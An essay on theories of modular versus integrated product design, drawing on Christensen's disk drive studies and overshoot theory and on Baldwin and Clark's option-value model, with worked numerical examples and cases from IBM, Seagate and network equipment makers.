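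But Canon adapted less well than Gans suggests. He says it maintained its market share throughout. Henderson and Clark report that it had 67% of the market for proximity aligners, 21% for scanners and 9% for the first steppers. Its stepper share was slightly below that of Perkin-Elmer, which they treat as a failure. Gans may mean Canon's share of all aligners together. But he also says Kasper introduced an aligner in 1965, three years before Henderson and Clark say the company was founded, so their figures are probably more reliable.

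A company can understand how parts interact without making them. Taji and Enami (2023) cite a study of the Dutch firm ASML, which beat its competitors in lithography in the late 1990s and early 2000s with a new architecture. ASML bought all its components from suppliers, but it learned about them from universities and research consortiums and could fine-tune them to work together. SunTour, by contrast, made every drivetrain part but still fell far behind its rival Shimano.

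Architectural innovations are much harder to identify in advance than in hindsight. Henderson and Clark did their interviews in 1987 and 1988, when the winning machines were already known. If researchers call an innovation architectural because established firms failed at it, the claim that established firms fail at architectural innovation is true by definition. Henderson and Clark's definition avoids this problem because it concerns the links between parts, and an engineer in 1973 could have worked out that a proximity aligner needs a more accurate gap mechanism. In principle, a design structure matrix for each machine would have revealed the change. But engineers fill in such a matrix from what they already know, and Kasper's engineers would probably have left out the dependencies that mattered. Perkin-Elmer's engineers correctly forecast how the individual components of steppers would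 improve, but did not foresee how much better those components would work together.

How a product divides into parts is also not enough to predict which firms will struggle. Henderson and Clark assume that a company's organization comes to mirror its product, which they admit is an approximation. Leo, in *Breaking Mirror for the Customers*, notes growing evidence against the related idea that more modular products go with more modular organizations. A fair test would have engineers classify new products before they go on sale, record how each company organizes its teams, and compare both with later market shares. Henderson and Clark, like Fixson and Park, instead studied industries whose winners they already knew.

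## Christensen's disk drives and the theory of overshoot, 1992–2002

Henderson and Clark blamed the failure of leading firms on what their engineers had stopped noticing, but the leading disk drive makers Christensen studied could build each new design and still lost their markets. Christensen (2002) recalls in *Opportunity and Threat of Disruptive Technologies* that in five of six generations of disk drives, a newcomer rose to the top and then lost its place to another newcomer. He concluded that drives were improving faster than their users' needs grew. He and two colleagues later built their theory of integrated and modular designs on this idea.

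### Every drive on the market

A friend told Christensen that disk drive makers were the fruit flies of business because they rose and fell so quickly that a researcher could watch many generations. For the study behind *The Innovator's Dilemma* (Christensen, 1997), he assembled the specifications of every disk drive model introduced worldwide between 1975 and 1994. With these he could identify which firms used each new technology first and how much it improved capacity and speed. He cites *Disk/Trend Report*, a trade publication, for his figures on typical drives.

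A disk drive stores data as magnetized spots on a spinning disk, and a head on a moving arm writes and reads them. Engineers could fit 1.7 million bits into a square inch of disk in 1973 and 1,100 million in 1995, an increase of about 35% a year. Of the 17 firms in the industry in 1976, all but IBM's disk drive operation had failed or been bought by 1995, and 109 of the 129 firms that entered after 1976 also failed.

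Christensen's data showed that established firms led every change that gave their existing customers more of what they already wanted, however difficult the change was. IBM and its rivals, for example, each spent more than $100 million developing thin-film heads. About sixty firms entered the industry between 1982 and 1986, but only four of them tried thin-film heads in their first products, and all four failed commercially. These findings contradicted Christensen's "technology mudslide hypothesis", his initial suspicion that the technology had changed too fast for established firms to keep up.

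He called these changes "sustaining". The leaders lost their markets to smaller drives, usually made from standard components, that were worse by the measures the leaders' customers used. He called this second kind of change "disruptive".

### Smaller disks

Until the mid-1970s, nearly all drives had 14-inch disks, and nearly all of them went into mainframes. Christensen estimated what mainframe users needed from the disk capacity that came with a typical mid-priced machine, which was about 130 megabytes (MB) in 1974. He did the same for the smaller computers that came later, and compared this need with the average capacity of new drives:

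| Disk size | First main customers | Yearly growth in capacity needed | Yearly growth in capacity supplied | Leaders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14-inch | Mainframe makers | 15% | 22% | Established drive makers |
| 8-inch | Minicomputer makers | 25% | Over 40% | Newcomers such as Shugart Associates and Quantum, from 1978 |
| 5.25-inch | Desktop computer makers | 25% | 50% | Newcomers, starting with Seagate in 1980 |
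| 3.5-inch | Portable computer makers | – | – | Newcomers: Rodime in 1984, then Conner from 1987 |

The first 8-inch drives held between 10 and 40 MB when mainframe makers wanted 300 to 400 MB. Minicomputer makers bought them because a 14-inch drive was too big and expensive for a machine that stood beside a desk, and they were willing to pay more per megabyte for a small one. The 8-inch drives improved so quickly that by the mid-1980s they held enough for the smaller mainframes and cost less per megabyte than 14-inch drives. Two-thirds of the 14-inch makers never introduced an 8-inch model. The rest did so about two years late, and eventually every 14-inch maker left the industry.

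The 5.25-inch drive shows how bad a new drive could look to existing customers. In 1981 a typical 8-inch drive held 60 MB, found data in 30 milliseconds and cost $50 per megabyte. A typical 5.25-inch drive held 10 MB, took 160 milliseconds and cost $200 per megabyte. But it weighed 6 pounds instead of 21 and cost $2,000 in total instead of $3,000, so it suited a desktop computer. Half of the 8-inch makers had introduced a 5.25-inch model by 1985, and the other half never did.

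Seagate led this change but was late to the next one, to 3.5-inch drives. Its engineers had working 3.5-inch prototypes in early 1985, two years before Conner shipped any drives. Seagate's marketing staff showed the prototypes to the company's existing customers, who made desktop computers. These customers wanted 40 or 60 MB for their next machines, but the prototypes held 20 MB and cost more per megabyte, so Seagate cancelled the project. Conner sold its drives mainly to makers of portable computers, who cared about weight, ruggedness and power consumption. It took in $113 million in its first year. Seagate began shipping 3.5-inch drives in 1988, when such drives reached the capacity that desktop users needed.

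When established firms introduced smaller drives, they performed as well as the newcomers' drives. This is Christensen's best evidence that engineering wasn't the problem, although other researchers later disputed how badly the established firms had done. Christensen argued that these firms were "held captive by their customers", who accurately told them that they had no use for a smaller drive.

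### Customers or habits?

Two cases in Christensen's data help to separate his explanation from Henderson and Clark's. The 14-inch Winchester drive, which sealed the disks inside the machine, replaced drives that used removable disk packs. The 2.5-inch drive put a smaller disk into portable computers. Both were architectural innovations because they rearranged known parts, yet established firms led both. Prairietek, a newcomer, announced the first 2.5-inch drive in 1989, but Conner had 95% of the market by the end of 1990. The laptop makers who already bought Conner's 3.5-inch drives wanted something smaller and lighter, so Conner had good reason to make it.

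The leading disk drive makers seem to have failed with a new arrangement of parts only when their customers didn't want it. But this can't explain Kasper's failure in chip-making machines, since its customers did want an accurate proximity aligner. So a company may fail because its customers lead it away from a new design or because its engineers misunderstand the design, and neither explanation covers both industries.

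### From disk drives to product architecture

The disk drive data show that a product's performance can exceed its users' needs, but not that modular designs then outcompete integrated ones. This is because Christensen recorded what each drive could do, not how much its parts depended on each other, and an 8-inch drive isn't obviously more modular than a 14-inch one.

Christensen and colleagues supplied the missing part of the argument in 2002. They describe their model as "deductively derived", meaning they reasoned from assumptions instead of fitting it to data. They wanted managers to know in advance which activities to keep inside the firm and which to leave to suppliers.

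Christensen's argument starts from the premise that customers' needs rise slowly. In the talk that Asymco transcribed, he gave the example of car engines, which carmakers improve every year, although traffic police limit how much of the improvement a driver can use.

Performance rises faster than customers' ability to use it because companies keep improving the product for their most demanding customers, who bring higher margins. Christensen cited a Bell Labs researcher's article about computer chips. Each year, manufacturers could put 60% more transistors on a given area of silicon, but circuit designers used only 20% more because they didn't have the time or money to design circuits that complex. If both rates held for five years, the number available would grow about tenfold and the number used about two and a half times.

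While a product still falls short of what customers need, a company has to get all the performance it can, and standard interfaces would force it to give some up. *The Innovator's Solution*, Christensen's 2003 book with Michael Raynor, applies this to manufacturing as well. In the early days of the mainframe industry, nobody could have run a business building mainframes to other companies' designs, because the machine's design and the factory's methods depended on each other.

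Once a product offers more performance than customers can use, its designer can give up some performance without losing customers. The book says that customers will still pay extra, but for speed, convenience and customization, which a modular design makes easier to provide. Christensen said that carmakers had cut the time to design a new car from six years to two by making their designs more modular, and that a Toyota dealer could deliver a car built to order in five days.

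Finally, clear interfaces let firms specialize by layer, as in Grove's second diagram, although this can take many years, as it did after System/360.

The argument depends most on the assumption that integrated products can't also be quick to change and easy to customize. But computer-controlled machines like those in Ulrich's trailer example would let manufacturers vary an integrated product. If automation also made redesign cheap, overshoot would give customers much less reason to switch to modular products.

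### A worked example

Suppose customers need 100 units of performance, and their need rises by 5% a year. The best integrated product offers 60 and the best modular one offers 45. Both improve by 25% a year because they benefit from the same advances in materials and components.

| Year | Need | Integrated | Modular |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 60 | 45 |
| 1 | 105 | 75 | 56 |
| 2 | 110 | 94 | 70 |
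| 3 | 116 | 117 | 88 |
| 4 | 122 | 146 | 110 |
| 5 | 128 | 183 | 137 |

To find exactly when a product becomes good enough, call the need *N*, the product's performance *P*, the growth of the product *g* and the growth of the need *n*. The time in years is

*t* = ln(*N*/*P*) ÷ ln((1 + *g*)/(1 + *n*)).

For the integrated product this is ln(100/60) ÷ ln(1.25/1.05), or about 2.9 years. For the modular product it is ln(100/45) ÷ ln(1.25/1.05), or about 4.6 years.

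Until year 2.9, neither product is good enough, and customers should prefer the integrated one because it comes closer. Between years 2.9 and 4.6, only the integrated product is good enough, so it should keep most of the market even though it has begun to overshoot. After year 4.6, both are good enough. The integrated product is still a third better, but these customers can't use the difference, so they should start to choose by price, variety and speed of delivery. The theory doesn't predict how quickly they will switch. Some may switch before year 4.6 if the modular product is much cheaper.

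Now suppose the need rises by 25% a year, as fast as the products improve. After four years customers need 244, the integrated product offers 146 and the modular one offers 110. The integrated product still provides 60% of what they need and the modular one 45%. Neither becomes good enough, so the theory predicts that the integrated product will keep its advantage for as long as these rates last.

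Between these two cases, the time a product takes to become good enough depends heavily on how fast the need grows. If the need grows by 20% a year, the integrated product takes 12.5 years and the modular one takes 19.6. A forecaster who expected 5% growth would have predicted a modular market fifteen years too early.

The example also assumes that the two designs improve at the same rate, and the theory gives no strong reason why they should. Suppose the modular product improves by 35% a year, perhaps because many companies compete to make each part, while the need and the integrated product both still rise by 25%. The modular product then overtakes the integrated one after about 3.7 years, when both provide only 60% of what customers need, so it wins without any overshoot. A shortfall therefore favours integration only if the modular product doesn't improve faster for long enough to catch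 up.

### Different customers at the same time

The example so far has treated all customers alike. Christensen usually drew their needs as a single line, but he told his audience in 2004 that it represented the median customer. Some people are never satisfied with the best product they can find, and others already have more than they can use. Christensen and colleagues therefore expect that, in markets that have grown large, vertically integrated firms will often dominate the most demanding tiers and specialized firms the less demanding ones.

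Suppose the market in the example also has a basic tier that needs 50 at the start and a demanding tier that needs 400, and that all three needs rise by 5% a year:

| Tier | Need at the start | Integrated product is enough | Modular product is enough | Expected leader in year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 50 | From the start | After 0.6 years | Modular |
| Middle | 100 | After 2.9 years | After 4.6 years | Integrated |
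| Demanding | 400 | After 10.9 years | After 12.5 years | Integrated |

In year 4, the modular product sells well in the basic tier and the integrated product still sells well in the demanding tier. The market as a whole has not gone modular, but the theory predicts this split, so the integrated product's survival is not evidence against it.

The disk drive figures show how much the choice of tier can matter. At Christensen's rate of growth, the typical mainframe needed about 350 MB in 1981, when a typical 8-inch drive held 60 MB. If the need rose by 15% a year and drive capacity by 40%, 8-inch drives would have become good enough for the typical mainframe around 1990. But they were already replacing 14-inch drives in smaller mainframes by the mid-1980s. A 14-inch drive maker that watched only its typical customer would have expected the threat several years too late.

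Intel nearly made this mistake with its processors. In the late 1990s, according to Christensen, cheaper chips from Cyrix and AMD cut Intel's share of the market for the cheapest computers from 90% to 30% in 18 months. The loss looked like good news for a while because Intel was selling more chips to demanding customers at higher margins, which raised its gross profits. This is evidence that companies lose different tiers at different times, but not evidence of which architecture wins, since all three companies sold the same kind of part.

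### What would refute the theory

The 2002 paper says that integrated firms will "often" dominate the demanding tiers, so only a pattern of exceptions could refute it. It would count against the theory if modular products regularly won tiers whose customers still lacked the performance they wanted most, even though a better integrated product was available at a similar price. It would also count against the theory if integrated products regularly kept a tier for many years after its customers had stopped paying for extra performance. Modular products should also win the least demanding tier first, and the theory can't explain a market in which they usually start at the top.

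These observations would test the claim about products, but the claim about firms needs separate evidence. If vertically integrated firms did no better in tiers with a shortfall than in tiers without one, the advice to managers would be wrong even if the claim about products was right.

Either claim becomes much harder to refute if its defenders can choose the kind of performance after the outcome is known, as they could choose between speed and compatibility for System/360. *The Innovator's Solution* allows this, because it says that companies prosper by integrating where performance, "however it is defined at that point", is not good enough. To make a real prediction, someone has to name the tier, the kind of performance and the level that counts as enough before they know who won.

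### Measuring overshoot in advance

Christensen could draw his lines for disk drives because he had nearly twenty years of data, but a manager has to guess how both lines will continue. In *Disruptive Technology Reconsidered*, Danneels lists five issues that needed more work, including how to define a disruptive technology and how to use the theory for prediction.

The line for need is harder to draw, and even Christensen's version is open to question. He treated the disk capacity that came with a mid-priced computer as the capacity its users demanded. But computer makers choose a disk size partly by cost. If users wanted 100 MB and could only afford 40, he would have recorded a need of 40, and a 60 MB drive would have looked like overshoot. His method therefore probably dates overshoot too early when the product is expensive.

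A company could instead measure how much of the product people use, such as how full their disks are. This would reveal unused capacity but couldn't predict what people will do with it. Christensen notes that in 1980 it wasn't at all clear that many people could ever use or afford a hard drive on their desks. He also says that the need for capacity in minicomputers grew as their owners learned how to use them. If people find new uses because more performance is available, then need depends partly on performance, and the point of overshoot can keep rising as the product improves.

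Asking customers has the same weakness. When Seagate asked its customers, they answered honestly about the next desktop computer but weren't thinking about portable ones.

Prices may be the best guide to overshoot. If customers in a tier used to pay 30% more for the faster model and now pay only 5% more, they probably have less use for the extra speed. A company can observe this separately for each tier, before modular products take over. But the premium may also shrink because the faster model has become cheaper to make or because more companies now sell one. Companies also can't learn from prices what customers would pay for something nobody sells yet.

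Even Christensen's own judgements could be hard to apply. In the 2004 talk he said handheld devices like the BlackBerry were not yet good enough and so needed an integrated design. He also said mobile phones had so many features that the limits now lay elsewhere in the system, and forecast that handsets would become modular. But some BlackBerry models could already make phone calls, so his theory could favour either an integrated or a modular design for them, depending on whether they counted as handheld computers or phones.

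## Design rules and the option value of modules, from 2000

In Christensen's theory, a company has no reason to adopt a modular architecture while its product still performs too poorly for its customers. Carliss Baldwin and Kim Clark offered a reason in *Design Rules* (2000), arguing that modules are valuable because designers can try several versions of each one and keep the best. This benefit depends on how uncertain the designers are about which version will work, so it can be large even when the product is far from good enough.

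The idea grew out of a puzzle about Sun Microsystems, a maker of engineering workstations founded in 1982. Sun built very fast computers from hardware and software that anyone could buy, and it practically gave away the technologies it invented. This approach went against the management principles that business schools taught, yet Sun largely drove out its rival Apollo, whose computers were also modular but less so than Sun's.

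Baldwin applied the theory of financial options to modules. The holder of an option may buy something later at a fixed price but doesn't have to, and a company that has developed a new module may likewise use it or not. Option value is the value of being able to try several versions of a module and keep the best, or keep the old one if none is better.

To get this value, a company first needs design rules, which are decisions it fixes early and shares with all designers so that separately built modules will work together. On the podcast The Innovation Show, Baldwin stressed that such rules let people who had no part in the original design create things that fit it. Baldwin and Clark call a module "visible" if it contains design rules for other modules. The rest are "hidden", so designers can change them without affecting anything else. In a personal computer, the graphics card is hidden.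 Gamba and Fusari (2009) point out in *Valuing modularity as a real option* that the processor is visible because a new one usually needs a new motherboard.

### Keeping the good half of a redesign

Suppose engineers redesign a computer's processor and its disk drive. The new processor makes the machine worth $30 more to a buyer, and the new drive makes it worth $50 less. If the design is integrated, the company has to take both changes or neither. Both together would make the machine worth $20 less, so the company keeps the old one. If the design is modular, the company can combine the new processor with the old drive, which makes the machine worth $30 more.

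The economist Robert Merton proved the general version of this in 1973. A collection of separate options is worth at least as much as one option on the whole collection, no matter how likely each outcome is. But the proof leaves out what the company pays to make the options separate.

### Six operators

Baldwin and Clark describe the ways of changing a modular design as six "operators". They didn't claim that the list was complete, but they insisted on a real example of each from the computer industry. The examples below include some from other industries:

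| Operator | What designers do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting | Divide a design into modules | IBM separated System/360's processors from its disk drives and printers |
| Substitution | Replace one module with a better one | A PC owner fits a new graphics card |
| Augmenting | Add a module with a new function | VisiCalc, the first spreadsheet program, gave people a new use for personal computers |
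| Excluding | Leave a module out at first but plan for it | An electricity company builds one small reactor, with connections ready for more |
| Inversion | Replace similar parts of several modules with one shared module | Two carmakers merge and make their car frames on one production line |
| Porting | Make a module work in other systems | Apple's iPod, at first only for Macintosh computers, becomes usable with Windows |

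Designers can also split an integrated design or replace it as a whole, but the other four operators work only on modular systems.

Inversion and porting partly work against option value. The merged carmaker saves the cost of a second production line, but its two brands can no longer try different frames. Baldwin and Clark expect inversion to follow a rush of experiments, once further trials bring too little improvement to justify their cost. So their theory doesn't predict that designs will keep dividing into more independent parts.

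Baldwin had hoped that engineers would plan their work with the operators, but hardly anyone did. She now thinks that people plan changes in groups, which makes sense because changes can't always be valued separately. A faster processor, for example, may be worthless without faster memory.

### The value of one module

Clark and Baldwin (2002), in *The Option Value of Modularity in Design*, name three things that determine a module's net option value: its technical potential, the cost of experiments and its visibility to other modules. Together with the module's size and the number of trials, they give this formula:

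*V* = σ√*n* × *Q*(*k*) − *C* × *k* − *Z*

- *V* is the module's net option value.
- σ (sigma) is its technical potential, which measures how widely the results of a redesign could vary for a module of size 1.
- *n* is the module's size, such as the number of design tasks in it.
- *k* is the number of trials, meaning new versions that designers develop side by side.
- *Q*(*k*) is the expected result of the best of *k* trials, as a multiple of the spread σ√*n*. A result worse than the old version counts as zero, because the designers then keep the old version.
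- *C* is the cost of one trial, which is higher for a larger module.
- *Z* is the cost of visibility, meaning the cost of redesigning other modules that have to change when this one does.

The designers choose the number of trials that makes *V* largest, and leave the module alone if no number of trials makes *V* positive. Clark and Baldwin value the whole system by adding up the values of the modules and subtracting the cost of creating the modular architecture.

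The formula contains the square root of *n* because good and bad luck partly cancel out across a module's tasks. If the tasks' results are independent, a module with four times as many tasks has only twice the spread.

Clark and Baldwin (2002), in *The Fundamental Theorem of Design Economics*, define *Q*(*k*) as the expected maximum of *k* parallel processes. If the results follow a normal distribution centred on the value of the old version, one trial has an even chance of beating the old version, and the average improvement when it does is about 0.8 standard deviations. *Q*(1) is therefore half of 0.8, or 0.4. *Q*(2) is about 0.68 and *Q*(3) about 0.89, so each extra trial adds less than the one before.

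### When modularizing pays

If a design has a spread of 100, in any unit of money, one trial of the whole design is worth 100 × 0.4 = 40. If the company splits the design into four equal modules, each has a quarter of the tasks and therefore half the spread, or 50. One trial of each module is then worth 4 × 50 × 0.4 = 80 in total. The company has done no more experiments than before, but it can now keep the good modules and reject the bad ones.

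Suppose that the company would lose 55 by modularizing, partly by writing the design rules and partly by giving up the performance that standard interfaces rule out. Before subtracting the cost of the trials, the values are:

| Trials of each part | Integrated design | Four modules | Four modules, less 55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 80 | 25 |
| 2 | 68 | 136 | 81 |
| 3 | 89 | 178 | 123 |

With one trial, the modular design is worth 25 and the integrated design 40, so the company should not modularize. With two trials of each module, the modular design is worth 81, which is 41 more than the integrated design with one trial. This gain requires four extra module trials, so modularizing pays if each extra trial costs less than about 10.

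The company could also try the integrated design twice, which is worth 68. If the second trial costs as much as four module trials, the modular design is still ahead by 13. Cheaper trials favour the modular design because the company runs more of them, and each trial is worth twice as much after the split.

Visibility can cancel this benefit for some modules. In the example, two trials of one module are worth about 34. If replacing that module would force changes costing 40 in the other three, the designers should leave it alone, even if the trials cost nothing. So we should expect hidden modules to change often and visible ones rarely. IBM's engineers, for example, could keep improving System/360's disk drives while its instruction set stayed in place.

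The result also depends on the modules succeeding or failing independently. If all four always did well or badly together, each would have a spread of only 25, and one trial of each would be worth 4 × 25 × 0.4 = 40, no more than before the split. *The Valuation of Modular Projects* (Rodrigues and Armada, 2005) extends the model to modules whose outcomes are correlated.

In a thought experiment based on System/360, Baldwin and Clark estimated that a modular system would be worth at least 25 times as much as a comparable integrated one. Before costs, 25 equal modules with 25 trials each would give about this figure, because splitting the design multiplies its value by √25 = 5 and the best of 25 trials is worth about five times as much as a single trial. But if a company also tried the integrated design 25 times, the modular system would be worth only about five times as much. Much of the 25-fold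 advantage would therefore come from running more trials, which cost money.

That somebody need not be the company that wrote the rules. Makers of plug-compatible disk drives paid for their own experiments, and IBM's customers could choose the best result. In *The Architecture of Participation*, Baldwin and Clark (2006) make a similar argument about open-source software, which anyone may copy and change. They use an economic model to show that making a program more modular gives developers more reason to contribute and reduces free riding, because developers can exchange work with one another.

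### Nobody could measure sigma

Managers who tried to use the formula asked Baldwin where they could get sigma. An investor can estimate how much a share price will vary from how much it has varied before, but unfinished disk drive designs have no price history because nobody trades them. Baldwin put the problem off for 15 years, hoping a simple solution would appear. She eventually concluded that for many technologies the probabilities cannot be estimated reliably.

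Gamba and Fusari improved another part of the model, the assumption that the company makes its trials and its choice in one round. In their version, the values of the modules rise and fall at random, and the company also chooses when to act. They calculate the result by simulating thousands of possible histories. At each step, a regression estimates the value of waiting, and the program compares it with the value of acting immediately.

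In one of their test cases, two new modules would add 7 and 9 to the value of a system. Developing them would cost 5 and 8, and writing the rules would cost 3. If the company split the system immediately, the gain and the cost would both be 16. But it can wait and split the system only if the modules become more valuable, so the opportunity is already worth something. Uncertainty can therefore make a split more valuable and give a company a reason to postpone it.

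Gamba and Fusari still needed a figure for how much each module's value varies, and they assumed one for their examples. They suggest that a company derive it from forecasts of revenue and costs. This may work for a new car frame, but for a new kind of computer the forecasts would be as uncertain as the figure itself.

In the second volume of *Design Rules*, published in 2024, Baldwin gave up probabilities. She relies instead on results that hold for any set of probabilities, such as Merton's, and on maps that divide a product's components into essential and optional ones. In her example of a cake, flour is essential and icing is optional. The cake has value without icing, but the icing has value only with a cake, so a cook can try several kinds of icing without risking the whole dessert. This method shows a company where it has options, but not whether those options are worth 55.

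In the first volume, Baldwin and Clark had assumed without much thought that the boundaries between firms follow the boundaries between modules. Baldwin later argued that a boundary between firms costs least where few dependencies cross it, because the two sides have little to coordinate. She and Lyra Colfer examined 142 cases and found that the boundaries matched in about two-thirds of them. Many of the exceptions worked well, often because two firms trusted each other enough to design a part together. A modular product therefore makes it easier for an industry to divide into specialists but doesn't force it to.

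### Evidence from software

Kevin Sullivan, William Griswold and two co-authors made an early attempt to apply the theory to software. In *The Structure and Value of Modularity in Software Design* (2001), they valued alternative designs for a small indexing program that the computer scientist David Parnas had used in 1972 to argue for information hiding. Their results agreed with his conclusions, but this is weak evidence for the theory because Parnas had chosen the example to illustrate the benefits of modularity.

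MacCormack, Rusnak and Baldwin (2007), in *The Impact of Component Modularity on Design Evolution*, studied a commercial software product through six major releases over 15 years. They treated each source file as a component and counted a dependency when one file called a function in another. This let them build a design structure matrix for every release by computer, without asking engineers to recall the dependencies from memory.

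The researchers expected modularity to affect different kinds of change differently. Programmers should find modular files easier to replace, so these files might change more often, but they should need less repair. The study therefore examined three kinds of change separately. Tightly coupled files were more likely to survive into the next release, and their dependencies changed more often for reasons unrelated to new features. The files that programmers added in each release were, on the whole, more modular than the existing ones.

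This is good evidence that programmers find modular parts easier to replace, which the theory depends on. But tightly coupled files may also have survived because they did essential work that no one wanted to remove. And since the study covers one successful product, it can't show whether customers would have preferred a more integrated rival.

Designers can also divide a product too finely. Ethiraj and Levinthal (2004), in *Modularity and Innovation in Complex Systems*, argue that too much integration slows improvement, while too much modularity can stop it. If separate teams keep changing two parts that depend on each other, each team's improvement can undo the other's.

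### Network equipment before and after 1994

The market for office networking equipment provides a better test of timing. In the early 1990s, several high-speed standards competed to succeed Ethernet, and no one knew which would win until Fast Ethernet did in 1994. Arrieta, Fontana and Brusoni (2023), in *On the strategic use of product modularity for market entry*, examined the first high-speed product of each of the 85 firms that entered this market during the decade.

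They counted a product as modular if it had a separate chassis. Xylan's OmniSwitch, for example, had five slots. One held the module for power and management, and the customer could fill the other four with modules for different standards and replace them later. IBM's LANStreamer also supported several standards, but in a single unit that customers couldn't extend.

Suppose the shared part of such a product costs 10 to develop, and the interface costs 6 plus 2 for each standard. Leaving aside the work specific to each standard, a modular product for three standards costs 10 + 6 + 6 = 22, while three integrated products cost 30. For one standard, the modular product costs 18 and the integrated one costs 10. So a firm should choose modules while it needs to bet on several standards, and an integrated design once it needs only one.

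The firms mostly did this. Before 1994, 27 of the 32 entrants started with a modular product, but from 1994 on, only 16 of 53 did. This reverses the order in Christensen's theory, and it happened while equipment makers were still mainly trying to solve network congestion.

However, these modules let a firm support rival standards, which isn't quite the same as trying several versions of a part and keeping the best. Established firms also kept selling modular equipment, which made up about a quarter of new products in 1998. Modular entrants were no more likely than other entrants to survive until 2006, so the study is better evidence of what firms chose than of how good those choices were.

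### Option value, overshoot and System/360

The two theories agree about many products but differ about when a modular design should win:

| | Customers lack performance | Customers have more than they can use |
|---|---|---|
| **Best version still uncertain** | Overshoot: integrated. Option value: modular | Both: modular |
| **Best version well known** | Both: integrated | Overshoot: modular. Option value: integrated |

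The ballpoint pen belongs in the bottom right. It has long been good enough, but designers have little left to discover about it, so option value explains its integrated design better than overshoot does.

Baldwin and Clark's calculation can also account for overshoot. Suppose that 30 of the 55 in the example was lost performance and 25 was the cost of the rules. Once customers have more performance than they can use, the 30 no longer matters. Four modules with one trial each are then worth 80 − 25 = 55, more than the integrated design's 40. But customers may also care less about improved modules. If that halves the spread, the modules are worth 40 − 25 = 15 and the integrated design 20, so the company should stay integrated. Overshoot therefore favours modules only if new versions still offer something customers want, such as a lower price or more variety.

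System/360 belongs in the top left of the table. In 1964 computers were slow and expensive, and engineers expected large improvements in circuits, memory and storage but couldn't know which designs would succeed. The overshoot argument implies that IBM should have waited to modularize, while the option value argument implies that it was right to go ahead. Customers gained the option of moving to a larger processor later, which mattered because, according to The Innovation Show, some had refused faster machines to avoid rewriting their software.

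So option value predicts the date of the modular design much better than overshoot does. But Baldwin and Clark developed their theory largely from this case, so it isn't an independent test, and Baldwin accepts the criticism that they generalized from a sample of one. Nobody measured sigma, the uncertainty, in 1964, so a defender of option value can say afterwards that it must have been high, just as a defender of overshoot can choose afterwards which kind of performance mattered.

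Option value also explains less well why vertically integrated firms kept their lead for another two decades. Twelve new sub-industries appeared between 1965 and 1975, which is consistent with the theory, but IBM remained the largest company. Overshoot may have contributed to its later decline, along with cheap chips and other causes historians have proposed.

The Control Data 6600 shows that uncertainty alone doesn't determine whether a modular design is better. Its designers faced the same rapid changes in technology as IBM's, yet they built an integrated machine. Their customers wanted the greatest possible speed, so losing performance to standard interfaces would have hurt them far more than it hurt a company that used its computer for payroll.

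## Where profits move when a product becomes modular, from 2001

A modular design can benefit customers but cost the company that introduced it most of its profits, as happened to IBM with the PC. After a six-year study of profitability, Christensen, Raynor and Verlinden tried to predict where such profits go in *Skate to Where the Money Will Be* (2001). They argued that most of the profit in a value chain, the series of stages that turns raw materials into a finished product, goes to the companies that own its interdependent links. At first, these companies make the finished product. When that product becomes modular, profit shifts to the makers of its components, and if the components become standardized too, it can shift further back along the chain.

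Christensen's 2003 book calls this the law of conservation of attractive profits, but in his 2004 talk he called it the law of conservation of modularity. The later name fits the design claim that, where two stages meet, one side has to be modular and adaptable so that engineers can optimize the other side, which isn't good enough yet. The earlier name fits the further claim that the profit goes to the side that engineers are optimizing.

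### Which side adapts

The programmer who wanted Microsoft to change 25 lines of Windows had to change the application instead. Programmers who write for Linux, an open-source operating system, don't need to ask. Christensen said that Linux is modular, so they can change whatever they like as long as they leave the interfaces alone. The operating system then adapts to the application. He gave similar examples from hardware in the talk that Asymco transcribed:

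| Setting | What isn't good enough | What adapts to it |
|---|---|---|
| Desktop computer | The processor and operating system | The rest of the computer |
| BlackBerry | The handheld device | The processor, which has only the functions the device needs |
| Web search | The search engine | Linux |
| Custom chips, in the future | The chip factory | The machines inside it |

The last row was a forecast. Factories often took three months to finish an order, which was too slow for makers of handheld devices, so Christensen expected fast factories to become very profitable. He said it would be crazy for Intel to sell its factories.

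The Linux example confuses permission to change the code with modular design. A licence gives programmers that permission, but only a modular design stops a change in one place from breaking something elsewhere. Microsoft may also have had commercial reasons to keep Windows closed. Asymco's *Law of conservation of modularity* denies that the reason was political, but supports this only with Christensen's argument about interdependence.

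### Why assemblers stop making money

Christensen asked his audience to imagine an engineer at Compaq whose boss wants a better computer than Dell's. The engineer can put in a faster processor or a bigger disk drive. But Dell can buy the same parts from the same suppliers and match the new model almost immediately, so neither company can charge extra for long.

Large assemblers also lose the advantage of size. Suppose an integrated computer costs $100 million to design and $500 to build. A company that sells a million of them spends $600 on each, while one that sells 100,000 spends $1,500 and probably can't survive. An assembler of modular computers might spend only $1 million on design and $580 on each machine. Its cost per machine is $581 if it sells a million and $590 if it sells 100,000, so small companies can compete.

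An assembler can protect its profits for a while by selling more powerful machines. Christensen compared Dell to the small steel mills that made reinforcing bars for 20% less than the big integrated mills. The small mills earned good profits until 1979, when the last integrated mills had left that market. After that, the small mills competed only with each other, and the price fell by 20%. Dell likewise needed higher-priced rivals, such as Sun, to undercut. The processor and the operating system limited how far Dell could move into Sun's market, so it was willing to pay Intel and Microsoft for improvements.

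### Checking the figures for IBM

Christensen argued that in the earlier stage, the maker of the whole product profits most. His evidence was that IBM had 70% of the market and 95% of the profit. He also said General Motors once had 55% of the car market and 80% of its profit. If these figures are right, IBM made about eight times as much profit per dollar of sales as its rivals, and General Motors about three times as much.

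Christensen's figure for IBM's market share is close to the Computer History Museum's, but his figure for its profit share is harder to check, and he gave no source for it in the talk. He dated both figures to the early years of computing, whereas he and his colleagues had used the same two percentages for the mainframe market of the early 1980s. IBM's position may have stayed that steady for twenty years, but it's safer to treat the figures as rough.

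Even if these figures are exact, they don't test the law well. A company's share of the profit made by all computer makers shows how it did against its rivals, but the law is about how profit is divided between computer makers and their suppliers. Christensen said that IBM's suppliers made no money but gave no figures for them. IBM also made many of its own components, so its profits combine what it earned from components with what it earned from the design of the whole machine. Baldwin's stock market figures, in which Microsoft had overtaken IBM by 1995, are better evidence that profits moved.

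### The car forecast

Christensen said in 2004 that carmakers were repeating IBM's mistake. Cars had become more than good enough for most drivers. His family had just sold a Toyota Corolla after about 180,000 trouble-free miles, and he had no use for a more reliable one. He believed carmakers were responding by making their designs modular. Dana, which used to supply axles, now supplied a complete rolling chassis, and Johnson Controls had moved from supplying seats to supplying whole interiors.

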